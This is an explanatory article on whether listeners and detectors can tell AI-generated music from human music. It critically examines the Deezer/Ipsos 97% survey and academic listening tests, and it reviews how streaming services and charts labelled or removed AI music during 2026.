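Songs that mix human and AI-generated parts are even harder to identify. Deezer says it does not typically tag AI-assisted music, and its published method missed 36.8% of the human recordings that Liu and colleagues had remixed with AI. *How Much AI Is in This Track?* (2026) estimates what proportion of a mixed recording's parts are AI-generated. This estimate would give more information than a yes-or-no flag, but would not identify the songwriter.

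A human recording of an AI-written song has no decoder peaks unless someone adds them in processing, so Blanco Brown's cover of "Walk My Walk" could pass a detector that flags Breaking Rust's version.

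## Whether listeners can tell AI music from human music

Deezer's detector relies on errors that people cannot hear, so listeners have to judge by the voice, the playing and the words. Listening tests measure how well people can identify AI-generated recordings by ear alone. In the best-known test, 97% of participants made at least one mistake in classifying three particular rock songs. The test's sponsor reported the number correctly, but the resulting headline in November 2025 was that 97% of people can't tell the difference. In academic tests from 2025 and 2026, listeners sometimes did no better than guessing and sometimes did clearly better.

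### How Deezer and Ipsos reached 97%

Ipsos, a market research company, ran the survey online for Deezer from 6 to 10 October 2025. According to Wendel, who announced the results for Deezer on 12 November, the sample was 9,000 adults aged 18 to 65 in the United States, Canada, Brazil, the UK, France, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan, with quotas to match each country's population. Participants first listened to three tracks, two fully AI-generated and one human.

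According to O'Brien's *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music* in The Verge, participants had to say which of three tracks, if any, were completely AI-generated, and they passed only if they got all three right. The 97% who failed therefore include everyone who got two right and one wrong.

Press reports often overstated the result. The headline of The Star's *Are you listening to bots?* (2025) called AI music "virtually undetectable". The Independent wrote that 97% had failed to pick the human-made music. That would have been a much easier task, because a random guess finds one human song among three a third of the time. BGR's *AI-Generated Music Is Everywhere* still reported after July 2026 that only 3% of listeners could tell the difference.

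Deezer had a commercial interest in the result, because automatic tags are more valuable if people can't identify AI music by ear. It had applied for two patents on its detection technology in December 2024 and begun tagging AI music in June 2025. This interest is no reason to doubt Ipsos's counts, but Deezer's announcement gave only the pass rate. The share of correct answers for each track would have been far more informative.

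### Why so few people passed

Someone guessing at random between AI and human would get all three tracks right one time in eight, or 12.5%. Among 9,000 people, that would be about 1,125, but only about 270 got all three right. The sample is too large for chance to explain the gap. Either something made people more likely to answer wrongly, or the scoring counted many undecided answers as mistakes.

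If every track was equally hard and each person's three answers were independent, the 3% pass rate means *p*³ = 0.03, where *p* is the accuracy per track. That makes *p* about 0.31, so participants would have classified about 31% of the tracks correctly, compared with 50% by chance.

The tracks were probably not equally hard, though. Accuracies of 60%, 50% and 10% also multiply to 3%, and they average 40%. If people's answers on the three tracks were independent, the average accuracy was at least 31%. Without independence, it could be as high as 68%, if everyone who failed got two tracks right. The 97% figure therefore doesn't show how often people misjudged a single song.

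Assuming that music is human would be enough to produce such a low pass rate. To pass, participants had to label both AI tracks and the one human track correctly. If they heard no difference between the tracks and called each one AI one time in five, they would pass 3.2% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8) and label 40% of individual tracks correctly. The assumption was sensible in October 2025, since nearly all the music most people had heard was made by humans.

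Some participants may have been unsure rather than fooled, which could also have lowered the score. Deezer's announcement does not list the answer options, so it is unclear whether people could choose "don't know". If they could, and if that counted as a failure, a group that chose it for 38% of the tracks and guessed at random for the rest would also pass about 3% of the time.

The pass rate might also have been very different with other songs. According to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025), all three songs were rock, and the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy. Its age may have made it sound obviously real to some people and oddly thin to others. Having 9,000 participants makes the result very precise for these three songs but doesn't make the songs representative of AI music.

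O'Brien got the three tracks from Deezer and played them to ten people with the same instructions. One person got all three right. Of the 30 individual judgements, 13 (43%) were correct, close to the 15 that guessing would average. O'Brien considered the results much less dire than Deezer's 97% failure rate, but the group was too small to contradict Deezer. Even if only 3% of people can pass, there is about a one-in-four chance that at least one of ten will.

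Several listeners told O'Brien that one song was so terrible and so obviously AI that it had to be a trap, so they answered that it was real. If the song was AI, they heard the difference but rejected the right answer. Such second-guessing can push scores below chance even when listeners can tell the songs apart.

### Tests with Suno and other generators

Researchers have no standard way of running these listening tests, according to the *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music* (2025), so percentages from different studies are hard to compare. Many call them Turing tests, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine's intelligence by whether it could pass for a person. Critics object that Turing's idea had nothing to do with musical quality, but that matters less here because the only question is whether listeners can tell AI music from human music.

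*Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative test for this purpose, because it used songs that ordinary Suno users had made and posted on Reddit between July 2023 and February 2025. The human songs came from independent artists in a 2019 collection, made before Suno existed. Participants heard four pairs, each with one AI song and one human song, and said which was AI-generated. They could also answer "both", "neither" or that they couldn't tell.

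Each person heard two random pairs, which could match a metal song with a pop song, and two pairs of similar songs. To find the similar pairs, the researchers used a program that turns a recording into a list of numbers describing its sound. They kept only same-genre pairs with a similarity above 0.8, where 1 is identical, and then picked ten by hand. Fewer than 2.5% of pairs reached that level of similarity.

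To check whether people were paying attention, the researchers included a fifth pair, which matched the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony with a song whose first line says it is not human. They kept the 308 participants who knew the Beethoven, identified it correctly, and had not heard any of the other songs.

These listeners correctly picked the AI song from a random pair 53% of the time, which is not reliably better than guessing. They were right 66% of the time when the pairs were matched in style, and 75% when the matched songs had lyrics. Matching probably helps because two songs in the same style differ in fewer ways, so an artificial voice or a strange mix stands out. In a random pair, listeners may focus on differences in genre instead.

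These results depend heavily on how one treats answers that didn't name a single song. Participants named one song in only 57% of their answers. They said "both" in 20%, "neither" in 16%, and could not decide in 7%. Every pair contained exactly one AI song, so none of those answers could be correct, and only 34% of all answers were correct. Random guessing in the 57% of answers that named one song would have produced a score of about 28%. A writer can therefore report the result of the same experiment as 75% or 34%, depending on which answers they count.

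Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that similarity caused the improvement. Their evidence is weaker than it looks because the matched and random pairs used different songs, and the random pairs came from only five AI songs and five human ones. The AI songs in the matched pairs may simply have been easier to recognise. The advantage remained when the researchers accounted for the difficulty of each pair, but chance alone would produce one at least as large about 10% of the time.

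In *M6*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found that listeners were about as accurate as if they had guessed. They gave 50 people ten clips each, half of them human-made, and the participants were right 50.4% of the time. With 500 judgements, that result is consistent with a true accuracy between about 46% and 55%. According to Li and colleagues, Suno's terms don't allow researchers to use its output for AI research, so they used other generators, including MusicGen, Mureka and AIVA.

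Most of those systems are older or simpler than Suno, so it is surprising that people did worse. The reason may be that much of the collection is instrumental background music, without voices or lyrics that could help listeners identify AI music. The recordings may also have made the task harder, since one of the generators was limited to ten seconds and some of the human music has half the sampling rate of a CD.

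| Test | Listeners | AI music | Task | Correct | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer and Ipsos | 9,000 | Two rock tracks, generator not stated | Classify three tracks | 3% got all three | 12.5% |
| O'Brien | 10 | The same two tracks | Classify three tracks | 43% of single judgements | 50% |
| Figueiredo and colleagues, random pairs | 308 | Suno songs | Name the AI song | 53% | 50% |
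| Figueiredo and colleagues, matched pairs | 308 | Suno songs | Name the AI song | 66% | 50% |
| Figueiredo and colleagues, matched pairs with lyrics | 308 | Suno songs | Name the AI song | 75% | 50% |
| Li and colleagues | 50 | Several generators, not Suno | Classify single clips | 50.4% | 50% |

The percentages for Figueiredo and colleagues cover only the answers that named one song.

*Perceiving AI in Music* (Oehler, Oldach and Zwißler, 2025) reported a result between these. Participants identified AI-composed songs only slightly more often than chance would predict.

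All these findings age quickly. Scientific American's *Can AI Music Ever Feel Human?* noted that Suno had released a more advanced model by the time Figueiredo and colleagues made their paper public. The newest songs in their study were from February 2025, eight months before Townsend released "Find Your Rest". If flaws are harder to hear in songs from newer models, listeners today may do worse than 66% on matched pairs. But they have also had more AI music to learn from, which could help them.

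### Training and familiarity

The evidence is divided on whether musicians are much better than other people at telling AI music from human music. In the study by Figueiredo and colleagues, people who had played an instrument for over ten years had about 3.5 times the odds of answering correctly as those who had played for less than a year. Years of formal music education seemed to make people worse, but this effect disappeared when the researchers left playing experience out of the analysis. It probably arose because education and playing experience overlap so much.

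Oehler and colleagues, however, found no significant effect of musical sophistication, which they measured with a standard questionnaire. *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments* reports that even listeners with at least three years of conservatory-level training performed essentially at chance on AI-generated excerpts and misattributed most of the human-composed ones. The generator in that experiment had learned a personal style from a small collection of music, so its output may have had little in common with a Suno song.

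Knowing about AI music seems to help listeners more consistently than a music degree does. In *Echoes of Humanity*, participants who were already familiar with AI music services such as Suno had about 2.4 times the odds of a correct answer. The odds fell by roughly a quarter for every ten years of age. Since the analysis took both factors into account, familiarity with these services does not fully explain the younger listeners' advantage.

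People showed no sign of improving during the test. In some versions of the analysis, accuracy fell slightly from the first pair to the fourth, perhaps because people got tired. Four pairs are too few to learn much from, and nobody seems to have tested whether a few hours of training with the right answers would make ordinary listeners good at telling AI music from human music.

### What people listen for

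Participants in *Echoes of Humanity* could explain their choices in their own words, and they wrote mostly about voices and lyrics. One person thought a singer was human because they could hear air hitting the microphone on the p's and b's. Others described voices as robotic, or concluded that lyrics that made no sense came from a machine. Comments about vocals, sound quality and technical details were more common with correct answers than with wrong ones, so those clues do seem to help.

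*Can you tell AI music from human music?* (Sun, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment with jazz and folk tunes. Listeners confidently cited complexity, repetition and melodic structure as clues, but these features did not consistently indicate whether a human or AI had composed the tune. Sun, a doctoral student in computer music, later played short melodies to an audience in a San Diego bar, and the audience was wrong about as often as it was right.

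These results are consistent with each other if the useful clues are in how a song sounds, not how it is composed. Scientific American describes a 1997 case in which an audience heard a pianist play a piece by David Cope's composing software and one by Johann Sebastian Bach, and took the software's piece for the real Bach. A human performed both, so the audience had only the notes to judge by. A song generator also has to produce the singer's breaths and consonants and the acoustics of the room, and it can get any of these wrong.

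Research on speech also suggests that voices give useful clues. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, 50 people judged whether voices were human or AI-generated. They scored 1.30 on d′ (d-prime), a measure of sensitivity where 0 means no ability to tell. This corresponds to about 74% accuracy for someone who leans towards neither answer. Unlike the Deezer pass rate, d′ separates the ability to hear a difference from a habit of answering "human". But these were speaking voices, and in songs, instruments can cover the flaws in a voice. Listeners also accept heavy processing on human singers.

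Longer listening may help. In *Echoes of Humanity*, people spent an average of three minutes on each pair, and those who took longer tended to be right more often, though the link was weak and may only mean that careful people take more time. The people who did no better than guessing in the experiments by Sun and by Li and colleagues heard short clips. But those experiments also used other generators and other kinds of music, so they can't show that length made the difference. Testing this would require playing ten seconds of a song to one group and the whole song to another.

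### Genre, and the missing test of gospel

People also judge by what they expect AI to sound like. Sun describes an experiment at the Missouri University of Science and Technology in which participants heard short excerpts of electronic and classical music, all composed by humans, and guessed whether a human or an AI had composed each one. Participants labelled the electronic pieces as AI more often, because they expected AI music to be repetitive and built from loops, and they usually identified the classical pieces as human.

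Solomon Ray and Sienna Rose may have benefited from the same expectation. Few people imagine an AI singer as a man singing gospel over a Hammond organ or a woman singing quietly over a jazz guitar. If listeners mainly suspect electronic music, a warm, old-fashioned sound would make them less suspicious. The Deezer participants may have been more willing to believe the rock songs were human for a similar reason.

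No published listening test seems to have used gospel songs or soul singing. *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (Stammer, Strauss and Knees, 2025) came closest. The researchers used the AI generators Suno and Stable Audio to make 76 clips in 15 styles, including soul, funk and disco. They told some of their 178 participants that the clips were a mix of human and AI music and asked them to rate each one from "definitely AI" to "definitely human". The researchers predicted that soul and jazz would seem more human than electronic music.

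Their experiment can't show whether people recognise an AI soul singer. The clips were all instrumental, so they lacked the voice, which listeners in the Brazilian study by Figueiredo and colleagues mentioned most. All the clips were also AI-generated. Without human soul recordings for comparison, a high rating for an AI clip could mean that it was convincing or that the listener thinks all soul music sounds human.

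The closest estimate for the two acts is therefore the 66% to 75% for matched pairs of Suno songs. It may be too high for gospel and neo-soul if people are less likely to suspect AI in those styles. It could also be too low for devoted gospel fans, who know how choirs breathe and singers phrase a line. *Echoes of Humanity* included pop, rock, hip-hop, electronic, metal, classical and ambient music, so it offers no evidence on either possibility.

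### AI songs in people's playlists

Deezer also said in November 2026 that 74% of the 6,672 music streaming users in that year's Ipsos survey thought their playlists held no fully AI-generated music. According to Wendel, nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services that October had at least one such track in their playlists.

The 74% and 57% figures can't be combined because they describe different people. Ipsos questioned users of any streaming service in eight countries, while Deezer's software examined the libraries of people who had just switched to Deezer. If both figures described the same people, at least 31% of them would have been wrong about their own playlists, because the two figures add up to 131%.

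People who switch may differ from other listeners in ways that raise or lower the 57%. Some may choose Deezer because it tags AI music, and may already have been avoiding such music. But people who bother to move their playlists probably have a lot of them, and a large collection is more likely to contain at least one AI song. If everyone had 1,000 saved songs, and only about one saved song in 1,200 was AI-generated, with the AI songs scattered at random, 57% of people would have at least one.

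The comparison still shows that a good number of people have AI songs in their playlists without knowing it, unless the new subscribers are very different from other users or Deezer's detector makes many more mistakes than the company claims. It doesn't show that most users do, or that AI music makes up much of what they hear.

These people may still be able to recognise AI music, since many who don't know they have AI songs have probably never thought to check. Someone may have saved a stranger's playlist and never played the AI track in it, or heard the track twenty times while cooking without wondering whether it was AI.

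In the surveys, awareness of AI music also appears to be changing. In 2025, 58% of streaming users believed their service had never recommended fully AI-generated music to them, and another 25% were unsure. In 2026, 32% of all respondents said they had never listened to such music, down seven points in a year. Someone can remember hearing an AI song somewhere and still believe, rightly or wrongly, that their own playlists contain none.

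### What chart success can reveal about listeners

The audience for an AI song can include people who couldn't identify it as AI-generated if asked, people who could but never wonder, and people who know and don't mind. Listening tests measure only the ability to identify it. Researchers tell participants that some of the music is AI-generated, which no Spotify playlist did in 2025. Many listeners came to suspect the Velvet Sundown and Sienna Rose by looking them up, which test participants can't do.

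Listeners may prefer an AI song whether or not they know it is AI, so preference doesn't show whether they can tell the difference. In *Melody or Machine* (2025), people compared songs and chose the one that sounded better overall. The researchers turned the choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a higher number means more wins. Songs by the generators Riffusion and Udio scored 1,106 and 1,093, human songs 1,033 and Suno songs 1,014. On the usual Elo scale, Riffusion's lead means that listeners would choose its songs over human ones about 60% of the time.

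Experiments on how people respond when they know music is AI-generated have had mixed results. PsyPost's *An AI label fails to trigger negative bias* describes one in which participants heard eight 30-second choruses from AI-generated pop songs, four with a human composer's name and four with an AI label. The AI label did not make them like the songs less, though researchers who study the question would have expected it to.

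Sarah Wu of Stanford and Kevin Holmes of Reed College, by contrast, found that participants engaged less deeply with music they believed an AI had made, even if a human had composed it, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI*. One of the experiments in *Is there a “mind” behind the music?* had 300 participants and used pieces by Beethoven, Mozart, Ravel and Ketelbey alongside AI-composed counterparts. People may care more about who composed a classical piece than about who made a cheerful pop chorus. Stammer and colleagues found that a person's general attitude to AI was the best predictor of how much they liked AI-generated music.

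The best explanation for Sienna Rose's success seems to be that people never asked whether she was AI, since many of them probably heard the songs through Spotify's recommendations. Some listeners believed she was real, but that doesn't show they would have failed a listening test. Others probably knew she was AI and listened anyway, since her audience kept growing for a while after the news reports of January 2026.

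Solomon Ray's sales are better evidence that some people knew the music was AI-generated and didn't mind, because another of Ray's songs led the gospel download chart about a month after Forrest Frank's warning. But some buyers may have seen only the Spotify biography and not known.

The success of Solomon Ray and Sienna Rose cannot show that listeners are unable to tell AI music from human music. To test that, a researcher would have to mix songs such as "Find Your Rest" and "Into the Blue" with human gospel and neo-soul recordings of similar style and quality, tell listeners that some were AI-generated, and record their answers for each song. Even if listeners scored well, both acts could still be popular, because people who can pick out an AI voice when asked may never try to when music is playing in the background.

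## February to December 2026: later AI singers and the labelling of AI music

IngaRose, an AI soul act, led iTunes sales charts in the United States and worldwide in April 2026. Solomon Ray had led only Apple's Christian lists. IngaRose's result looked like a bigger success, but a short burst of buying could have produced it too.

Apple and Spotify largely relied on IngaRose's maker to disclose that the singer was AI-generated. Apple left the tagging of AI music to the companies that supplied the songs, and Spotify introduced its voluntary AI credits only that month. Deezer was the main exception, because it used software to look for AI music whether or not anyone had declared it.

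Enlly Blue, another AI singer, drew millions of plays on streaming services. An image in Marshall (2026), *AI-generated artists still get millions of plays on streaming services*, shows the singer on stage in black and white with an old-fashioned microphone. By December, Deezer, Spotify, Apple, YouTube and Tidal had all announced measures on AI music, but the same release could still have an AI label on one service and none on another.

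### Spotify gives up its neutrality

In a 2025 statement quoted by GBH, Spotify said that it "doesn't dictate how artists present their work" and that artists could publish under a band name or pseudonym. In January 2026, it told the BBC that it neither promoted nor penalised music made with AI tools. By August it had decided to review how artists presented themselves and to stop recommending those that turned out to be AI-generated characters.

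Spotify's first new measure was AI Credits, which lets artists declare that AI contributed to a song's lyrics, vocals or instruments. The distributor passes this information to Spotify. Houghton (2026) reports in *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations* that listeners can find the credits in the song details in the mobile app. The system works only if the distributor takes part and the artist volunteers the information.

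Spotify said in August that it was receiving tens of thousands of AI credits a day. Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day that summer, and Spotify probably received a similar number, because distributors send most music to all the services at once. These figures can't be used to work out how many makers didn't declare their use of AI, since one song can have several credits and human musicians also declare small uses of AI. But a maker who wants people to think the singer is human has an obvious reason to leave the credits blank.

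Spotify announced its AI Persona badge on 11 August and began showing it in mid-September. According to Spotify, artists can declare that a profile represents an AI persona, but the company's reviewers also look for names and pictures that appear to represent a photorealistic AI-generated person. PPC Land's *Spotify drops AI Persona artists from recommendations in mid September* (2026) reports that profiles the reviewers identify are labelled "Likely AI Persona". The artist can then confirm that the profile represents an AI persona or appeal.

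Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026) notes that the badge also appears in search results and beside songs in playlists. This improves on a note in a biography, because people who hear a song in a playlist rarely open the artist's page. Spotify started with artists whose audiences exceeded thresholds it didn't disclose.

Spotify also excludes badged artists from its editorial playlists and personalised recommendations, unless a listener shows interest, for example by following AI personas. Recommendations probably brought the Velvet Sundown and Sienna Rose many of their early listeners, so a new AI act with a badge would have to find its first audience some other way.

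The badge covers the artist's public identity, not how the music was made. If Telisha Jones released her fully AI-generated Suno recordings under her own name and photograph, Spotify's rule would give reviewers no reason to badge her. An AI act with a cartoon or a sunset as its picture could also avoid the badge. PPC Land raises the reverse problem, in which a real performer uses AI-generated portraits or a human sings the vocals for a fictional front person. Spotify had not explained how it would treat either case.

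Judging the profile does have a practical advantage. A detector may fail when a company changes its music generator, but that change doesn't make a fake portrait look more real.

Spotify also introduced a badge called Verified by Spotify, which confirms that an artist is a real person. CBS News wrongly described it as showing whether a person or AI created a song. Houghton explains that musicians who use AI as a tool can keep the badge if they present themselves honestly. AI personas are not eligible, though Solomon Ray and Sienna Rose both had Spotify's earlier blue check.

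### What the other services do

Deezer's labels come from its detector, so they concern the sound and not the singer's appearance. The writer of Music Business Worldwide's *Label the slop* heard a song in a British clothes shop and identified the act as Sunlashed using Shazam, an app that recognises recordings. Deezer had tagged the act as AI-generated, but Spotify, Apple Music and Amazon Music had not. Even Deezer's tag was no help in the shop until the writer looked up the act.

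Apple relies on Transparency Tags, which labels and distributors supply with the music. It described the tags as "a concrete first step". PYMNTS's *Who Made This Song?* points out the weakness of asking those who upload AI music to report it themselves.

Apple's labels apply to music in which AI played a material role, according to Absolute Label Services' *How Spotify & Apple Music Are Increasing AI Transparency*. A human singer with an AI-generated band might therefore get a label from Apple but no badge from Spotify.

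YouTube Music began labelling songs on 14 October. McNeal (2026), in *Hate AI songs?*, reports that the label covers music "primarily" created by generative AI, such as a song whose composition and vocals both came from a model. By that standard, Xania Monet's songs would qualify even though Jones wrote the words. The label appears on the player page, and people can tap it for details. Deezer already had a filter to remove AI-generated music, and YouTube was developing its own, according to ROMBO Magazine's *YouTube Starts Labelling AI-Generated Music, With a Listener Filter Still to Come* (2026).

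Tidal took the strictest approach. It had already stopped paying royalties on fully AI-generated tracks, and it announced that it would remove them from 9 December. Removal spares listeners from having to check a label, but it does more harm to human musicians whose songs are mistaken for AI. Deezer stops recommending a song it flags, but listeners can still find it by searching, which they can't do once Tidal removes a song.

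Removing the music could also destroy evidence. Sienna Rose's early albums, which had different women on the covers, disappeared from Spotify, but people who wondered about her later found them on Tidal.

| Measure | What triggers it | What listeners see | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer's tags | The detector's result | A notice on the album | Altered audio and unfamiliar generators |
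| Spotify's AI Credits | A declaration by the artist | A note in the song details | Songs whose makers say nothing |
| Spotify's AI Persona | A declaration, or a review of the name and pictures | A badge on the profile, in search and in playlists | AI music without a photorealistic fake singer |
| Apple's tags | A declaration by the label or distributor | A label on the music | Songs whose suppliers say nothing |
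| YouTube's labels | Music made primarily by AI | A label on the player page | Songs in which AI played a smaller part |
| Tidal's removal | Fully AI-generated music | Nothing, because the track is gone | Songs that Tidal fails to identify |

### The 75 million tracks and the 50 million tracks

In a progress report published on 20 October 2026, Spotify said it had removed more than 75 million "spammy tracks" from the service and had stopped recommending more than 50 million "slop and spam" tracks, which remained available. News accounts have since mixed up the two figures. Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges, Removes 75 Million “Spammy Tracks”* (2026), which quotes Spotify's statement at length, and McNeal's *Spotify’s war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions* (2026) both treat them as separate groups of tracks.

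The 75 million removals that Spotify cited in October had happened earlier. Spotify gave the same figure in September 2025 for the previous 12 months, according to eWeek's *Spotify Removes 75M AI Spam Tracks in Major Crackdown*. Sam Duboff, who directs Spotify's artist marketing and policy, repeated it in summer 2026 in TechCentral.ie's *Spotify removes 75m AI ‘slop’ tracks from its platform*. Because Spotify always said "more than", the total may have grown since, but its October statement was not evidence of a sudden purge.

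Neither figure is a count of AI songs, because Spotify was also looking for duplicates, artificially short tracks and titles designed to manipulate search results. A person can produce all of these without a song generator. Spotify said it combined listeners' behaviour, upload patterns and several outside detection tools because no single signal was enough.

According to the same statement, Spotify had put AI Persona badges on thousands of profiles. AI tracks far outnumber these profiles, but one profile can hold dozens of songs, and Spotify had started with the most-visited profiles.

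### Chart rules

Sweden's official chart excludes songs that are mainly AI-generated. The BBC reported that in January 2026 IFPI Sweden, the record industry body behind the chart, excluded "Jag vet, du är inte min" under this rule. The folk-pop song, by an act called Jacub, had become a hit on Spotify in Sweden.

Billboard was more permissive and still included "Find Your Rest" in its year-end gospel chart for 2026.

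Tate (2026), in *Major labels call for AI slop songs to be banned*, reported on 29 July 2026 that the major record companies wanted chart compilers around the world to exclude such songs. ArtistDirect described the proposal as targeting unlicensed AI music, not all AI music.

A rule like Sweden's excludes a song from the chart if AI made most of it. A licensing rule would allow a fully AI-generated song if the generator's owner had permission to train on the recordings it used. That would protect the record companies' rights, but it would not help a gospel singer who loses a chart position to a song made with a licensed generator.

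A licensing rule would also be harder to apply to a particular song. Suno had settled with Warner by late July but not with Universal or Sony, so the companies could disagree about whether Suno's music was licensed. A chart compiler would need to know which program made the recording, and perhaps which version. A detector may help with that, but uploaders and distributors are more likely to know.

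According to a headline by Houghton, Universal and Sony sued DistroKid in October to reveal the scale of Suno and AI music. Townsend had used DistroKid to distribute Solomon Ray's Christmas EP.

### The leaked record-company study

On 7 December The Guardian reported on a leaked study by one of the three major record companies, which it did not name. *Leaked Label Report Exposes Unlabeled AI Music on Streamers* (Houghton, 2026) says that AI-generated tracks with millions of plays had no AI label on Spotify, Apple Music, YouTube, Deezer or Tidal, though often another service had labelled the same release. The examples included releases by Sienna Rose and Enlly Blue.

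The record company has a commercial interest in the subject because its artists compete with AI acts for plays. But the streaming services' replies broadly support its finding that labels were inconsistent. YouTube added labels to the tracks that The Guardian had pointed out, presumably because it believed they were made with AI.

Deezer, which the study rated the most consistent, admitted that its detector could miss AI music when uploaders used tools to remove the traces it detects. The company expected a future update to catch the tracks in question.

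Spotify replied that it was making its service more transparent and did not promote AI-generated music in its algorithms or playlists. It also said it labelled AI personas only when listeners might mistake them for humans. That doesn't explain why some of the acts presenting themselves as human musicians still had no badge when the article appeared. They may have fallen below Spotify's audience threshold, or its reviewers may not have reached them or may have judged them differently.

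Reports differ on Apple's reply. Houghton says that Apple was notifying the relevant labels and distributors so that they could review the tracks and add AI tags. The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı (2026) says that neither Apple nor Tidal stated whether it would label the music. These accounts could both be accurate, because Apple could ask suppliers to review tracks without promising to label the music itself if they refused. Houghton says that Tidal did not respond to The Guardian. Tidal was two days away from its announced removal of AI music, and had found that more than 43% of its uploads over three months were AI-generated.

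The study shows that well-known AI acts could remain unlabelled months after the services announced their measures. It is weaker evidence of how common this was, because neither Houghton nor Anadolu Ajansı gives the number of tracks examined or the share without a label.

The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex, a former technology executive, told The Guardian that the services were "very permissive" and relied too heavily on uploaders to disclose AI. Jamie Njoku-Goodwin, who used to run the trade body UK Music, rejected the claim that AI music is too difficult to police, citing Deezer's refusal to pay royalties on it and Tidal's coming ban. These examples show that a service can act against the AI music it identifies, but not that it can identify nearly all of it. Deezer's reply suggests that a determined uploader can still avoid detection.

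### What a label changes

Experiments have produced mixed results on whether an AI label makes people enjoy a song less. The label did not lower ratings of pop choruses, but Wu and Holmes found that people engaged less with music when they believed its composer was an AI. Both results could be right, because people can like a catchy chorus without engaging deeply with it.

Both experiments made sure participants knew what they were supposedly hearing. On a streaming service, someone driving or cooking may play music for an hour without looking at the screen. A label there probably affects the average listener less than it would in an experiment, though it may matter a great deal to someone who looks for it.

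Evidence from outside music suggests that the effect could be larger. PPC Land cites a 2025 survey of 3,000 American adults, commissioned by the media company Raptive, in which readers' trust fell by nearly half when they suspected that content was AI-generated. But listeners don't rely on a love song to be accurate the way readers rely on an article. Gospel may be closer to an article, because many listeners expect the singer's testimony to be true.

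The two acts' histories don't settle the matter. Solomon Ray's songs continued to top the gospel download chart after Forrest Frank told his followers about the act, and Sienna Rose's audience grew for a while after the BBC's report. In both cases the news informed listeners, as a small label on a song would, but it also brought publicity, so curious people may have replaced listeners who left.

Spotify's badges will not isolate the effect of labelling either, because the company stops recommending an act when it labels it. A fall in plays could come entirely from the lost recommendations. Deezer also combines the two measures. A better experiment would show the label to a random half of listeners, recommend the song equally to both groups, and compare how often each group skipped or saved it. The services could easily run this experiment, and would learn whether people object to AI music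 or only to being misled about it.

Losing recommendations probably hurts the makers more than being labelled, because a listener can still choose to play a labelled song but not one they never come across. Houghton also reported on 7 December that YouTube was cutting royalties for AI music, which would reduce a maker's income even if they kept all their listeners.

The direct effect on most people's listening would be small. Barmack (2026) reports in *Apple Music's Big AI Test* that AI-generated music made up a third of new uploads but less than 0.5% of listening. Deezer estimates a somewhat higher share of plays, at 1% to 3%. Most AI tracks have almost no listeners to inform, so a service could do a lot of good by checking the few hundred AI acts that people actually play.

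### What listeners say they want

Deezer and Ipsos published a survey of 9,000 people in November 2026, in which 80% agreed that services should label both fully AI-generated and AI-assisted music. According to Wendel, 72% of streaming users wanted to know when their service recommended fully AI-generated songs. 60% thought such songs should not appear in the main charts alongside human music.

A smaller share of streaming users, 41%, said they would like to filter out AI music, while 61% would listen to a fully AI-generated song at least once out of curiosity, down five points from a year earlier. Many people evidently want to be told about AI music but don't necessarily want it removed, which is an argument for Deezer's filter or YouTube's labels over Tidal's ban.

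These answers suit Deezer's business, and people can easily support labels in a survey because they give up nothing by doing so. The answers on filters are somewhat more informative because a filter would change what people hear.

Attitudes varied by country. In France, 88% of respondents wanted clear labels on fully AI-generated music and 90% on AI-assisted music. In Brazil, 61% called AI a potentially valuable tool for making music, compared with 35% across all eight countries. In the United States, that share had dropped 17 points in a year, to 37%. The survey includes no explanation for the drop, which came after a year in which AI acts had repeatedly made the news by topping American charts.

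People also distinguished between uses of AI. Fifty-four per cent thought it unacceptable for their favourite artist to use AI to create a full track with little human involvement, while 45% accepted AI for producing, mixing or mastering. Yet most wanted labels on AI-assisted music too. If a service labelled all such music, an album might need a label because the singer used Landr to adjust its loudness, and listeners who saw labels on half the songs in a playlist would soon stop noticing them.

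### The case for compulsory labels and the case against

Several music industry organisations proposed a common labelling system in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Music industry launches AI-generated content labels* (2026). Smithsonian Magazine's *AI Music Is Already Here* compares the system to the labels for explicit lyrics. Dennis Kooker, who runs Sony Music's global digital business, had said in March that "transparency shouldn't be optional".

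The European Union's AI Act now requires some disclosure. Its transparency rules, set out in Article 50, took effect on 2 August 2026 and carry fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. PPC Land explains that companies providing AI generators must add machine-readable marks to their output. If those marks survived conversion and editing, a streaming service could use them to identify AI music instead of guessing from the sound.

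People who publish AI-generated content have a narrower duty to label deepfakes and AI-written text on matters of public interest. A deepfake normally imitates a real person, so it is unclear whether the duty covers an invented singer like Sienna Rose, who does not imitate anyone specific. PPC Land notes that the European Commission's guidelines do not specifically address AI-generated artist portraits.

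Supporters of compulsory labels argue that people should be able to decide what they support. A subscriber who wants to help human musicians can't do so if an artist's page describes a computer-generated voice as a singer with a life story. Some Sienna Rose fans were disappointed even though they liked the songs, which suggests that this choice matters to them.

Voluntary systems also favour the least honest makers. Jones told the public about Suno, while Rose's maker said nothing. Under Spotify's policy, a maker who discloses AI use loses recommendations at once, but one who keeps quiet loses them only if reviewers find the profile. The added penalty for being found out seems to be little more than the word "Likely" on the badge, so a maker who cares only about money has good reason to keep quiet. A compulsory rule would change this only if the penalty for breaking it outweighed what makers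 lose by obeying it.

Any such rule is hardest to apply to songs made partly with AI. Duboff said in July that it was becoming harder to tell what counts as AI music. Kid Rock used Suno for a choir and an orchestra on songs he said it hadn't written. A single "AI" label would put his album in the same category as a song made from one line of text. Separate credits for words, voice and instruments would be more accurate. The European Commission's free icons are a simpler compromise, and include one for fully generated content and one for partially modified content.

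The comparison with explicit lyrics is also limited, because anyone can hear a swear word but many people can't reliably tell whether a voice came from Suno. Enforcement would therefore depend on detectors, which could wrongly flag a human musician's work as AI-generated. An appeal to a human reviewer would help, particularly if the musician could produce the original session files. Amateurs who record at home and don't keep their files would have more trouble proving their case.

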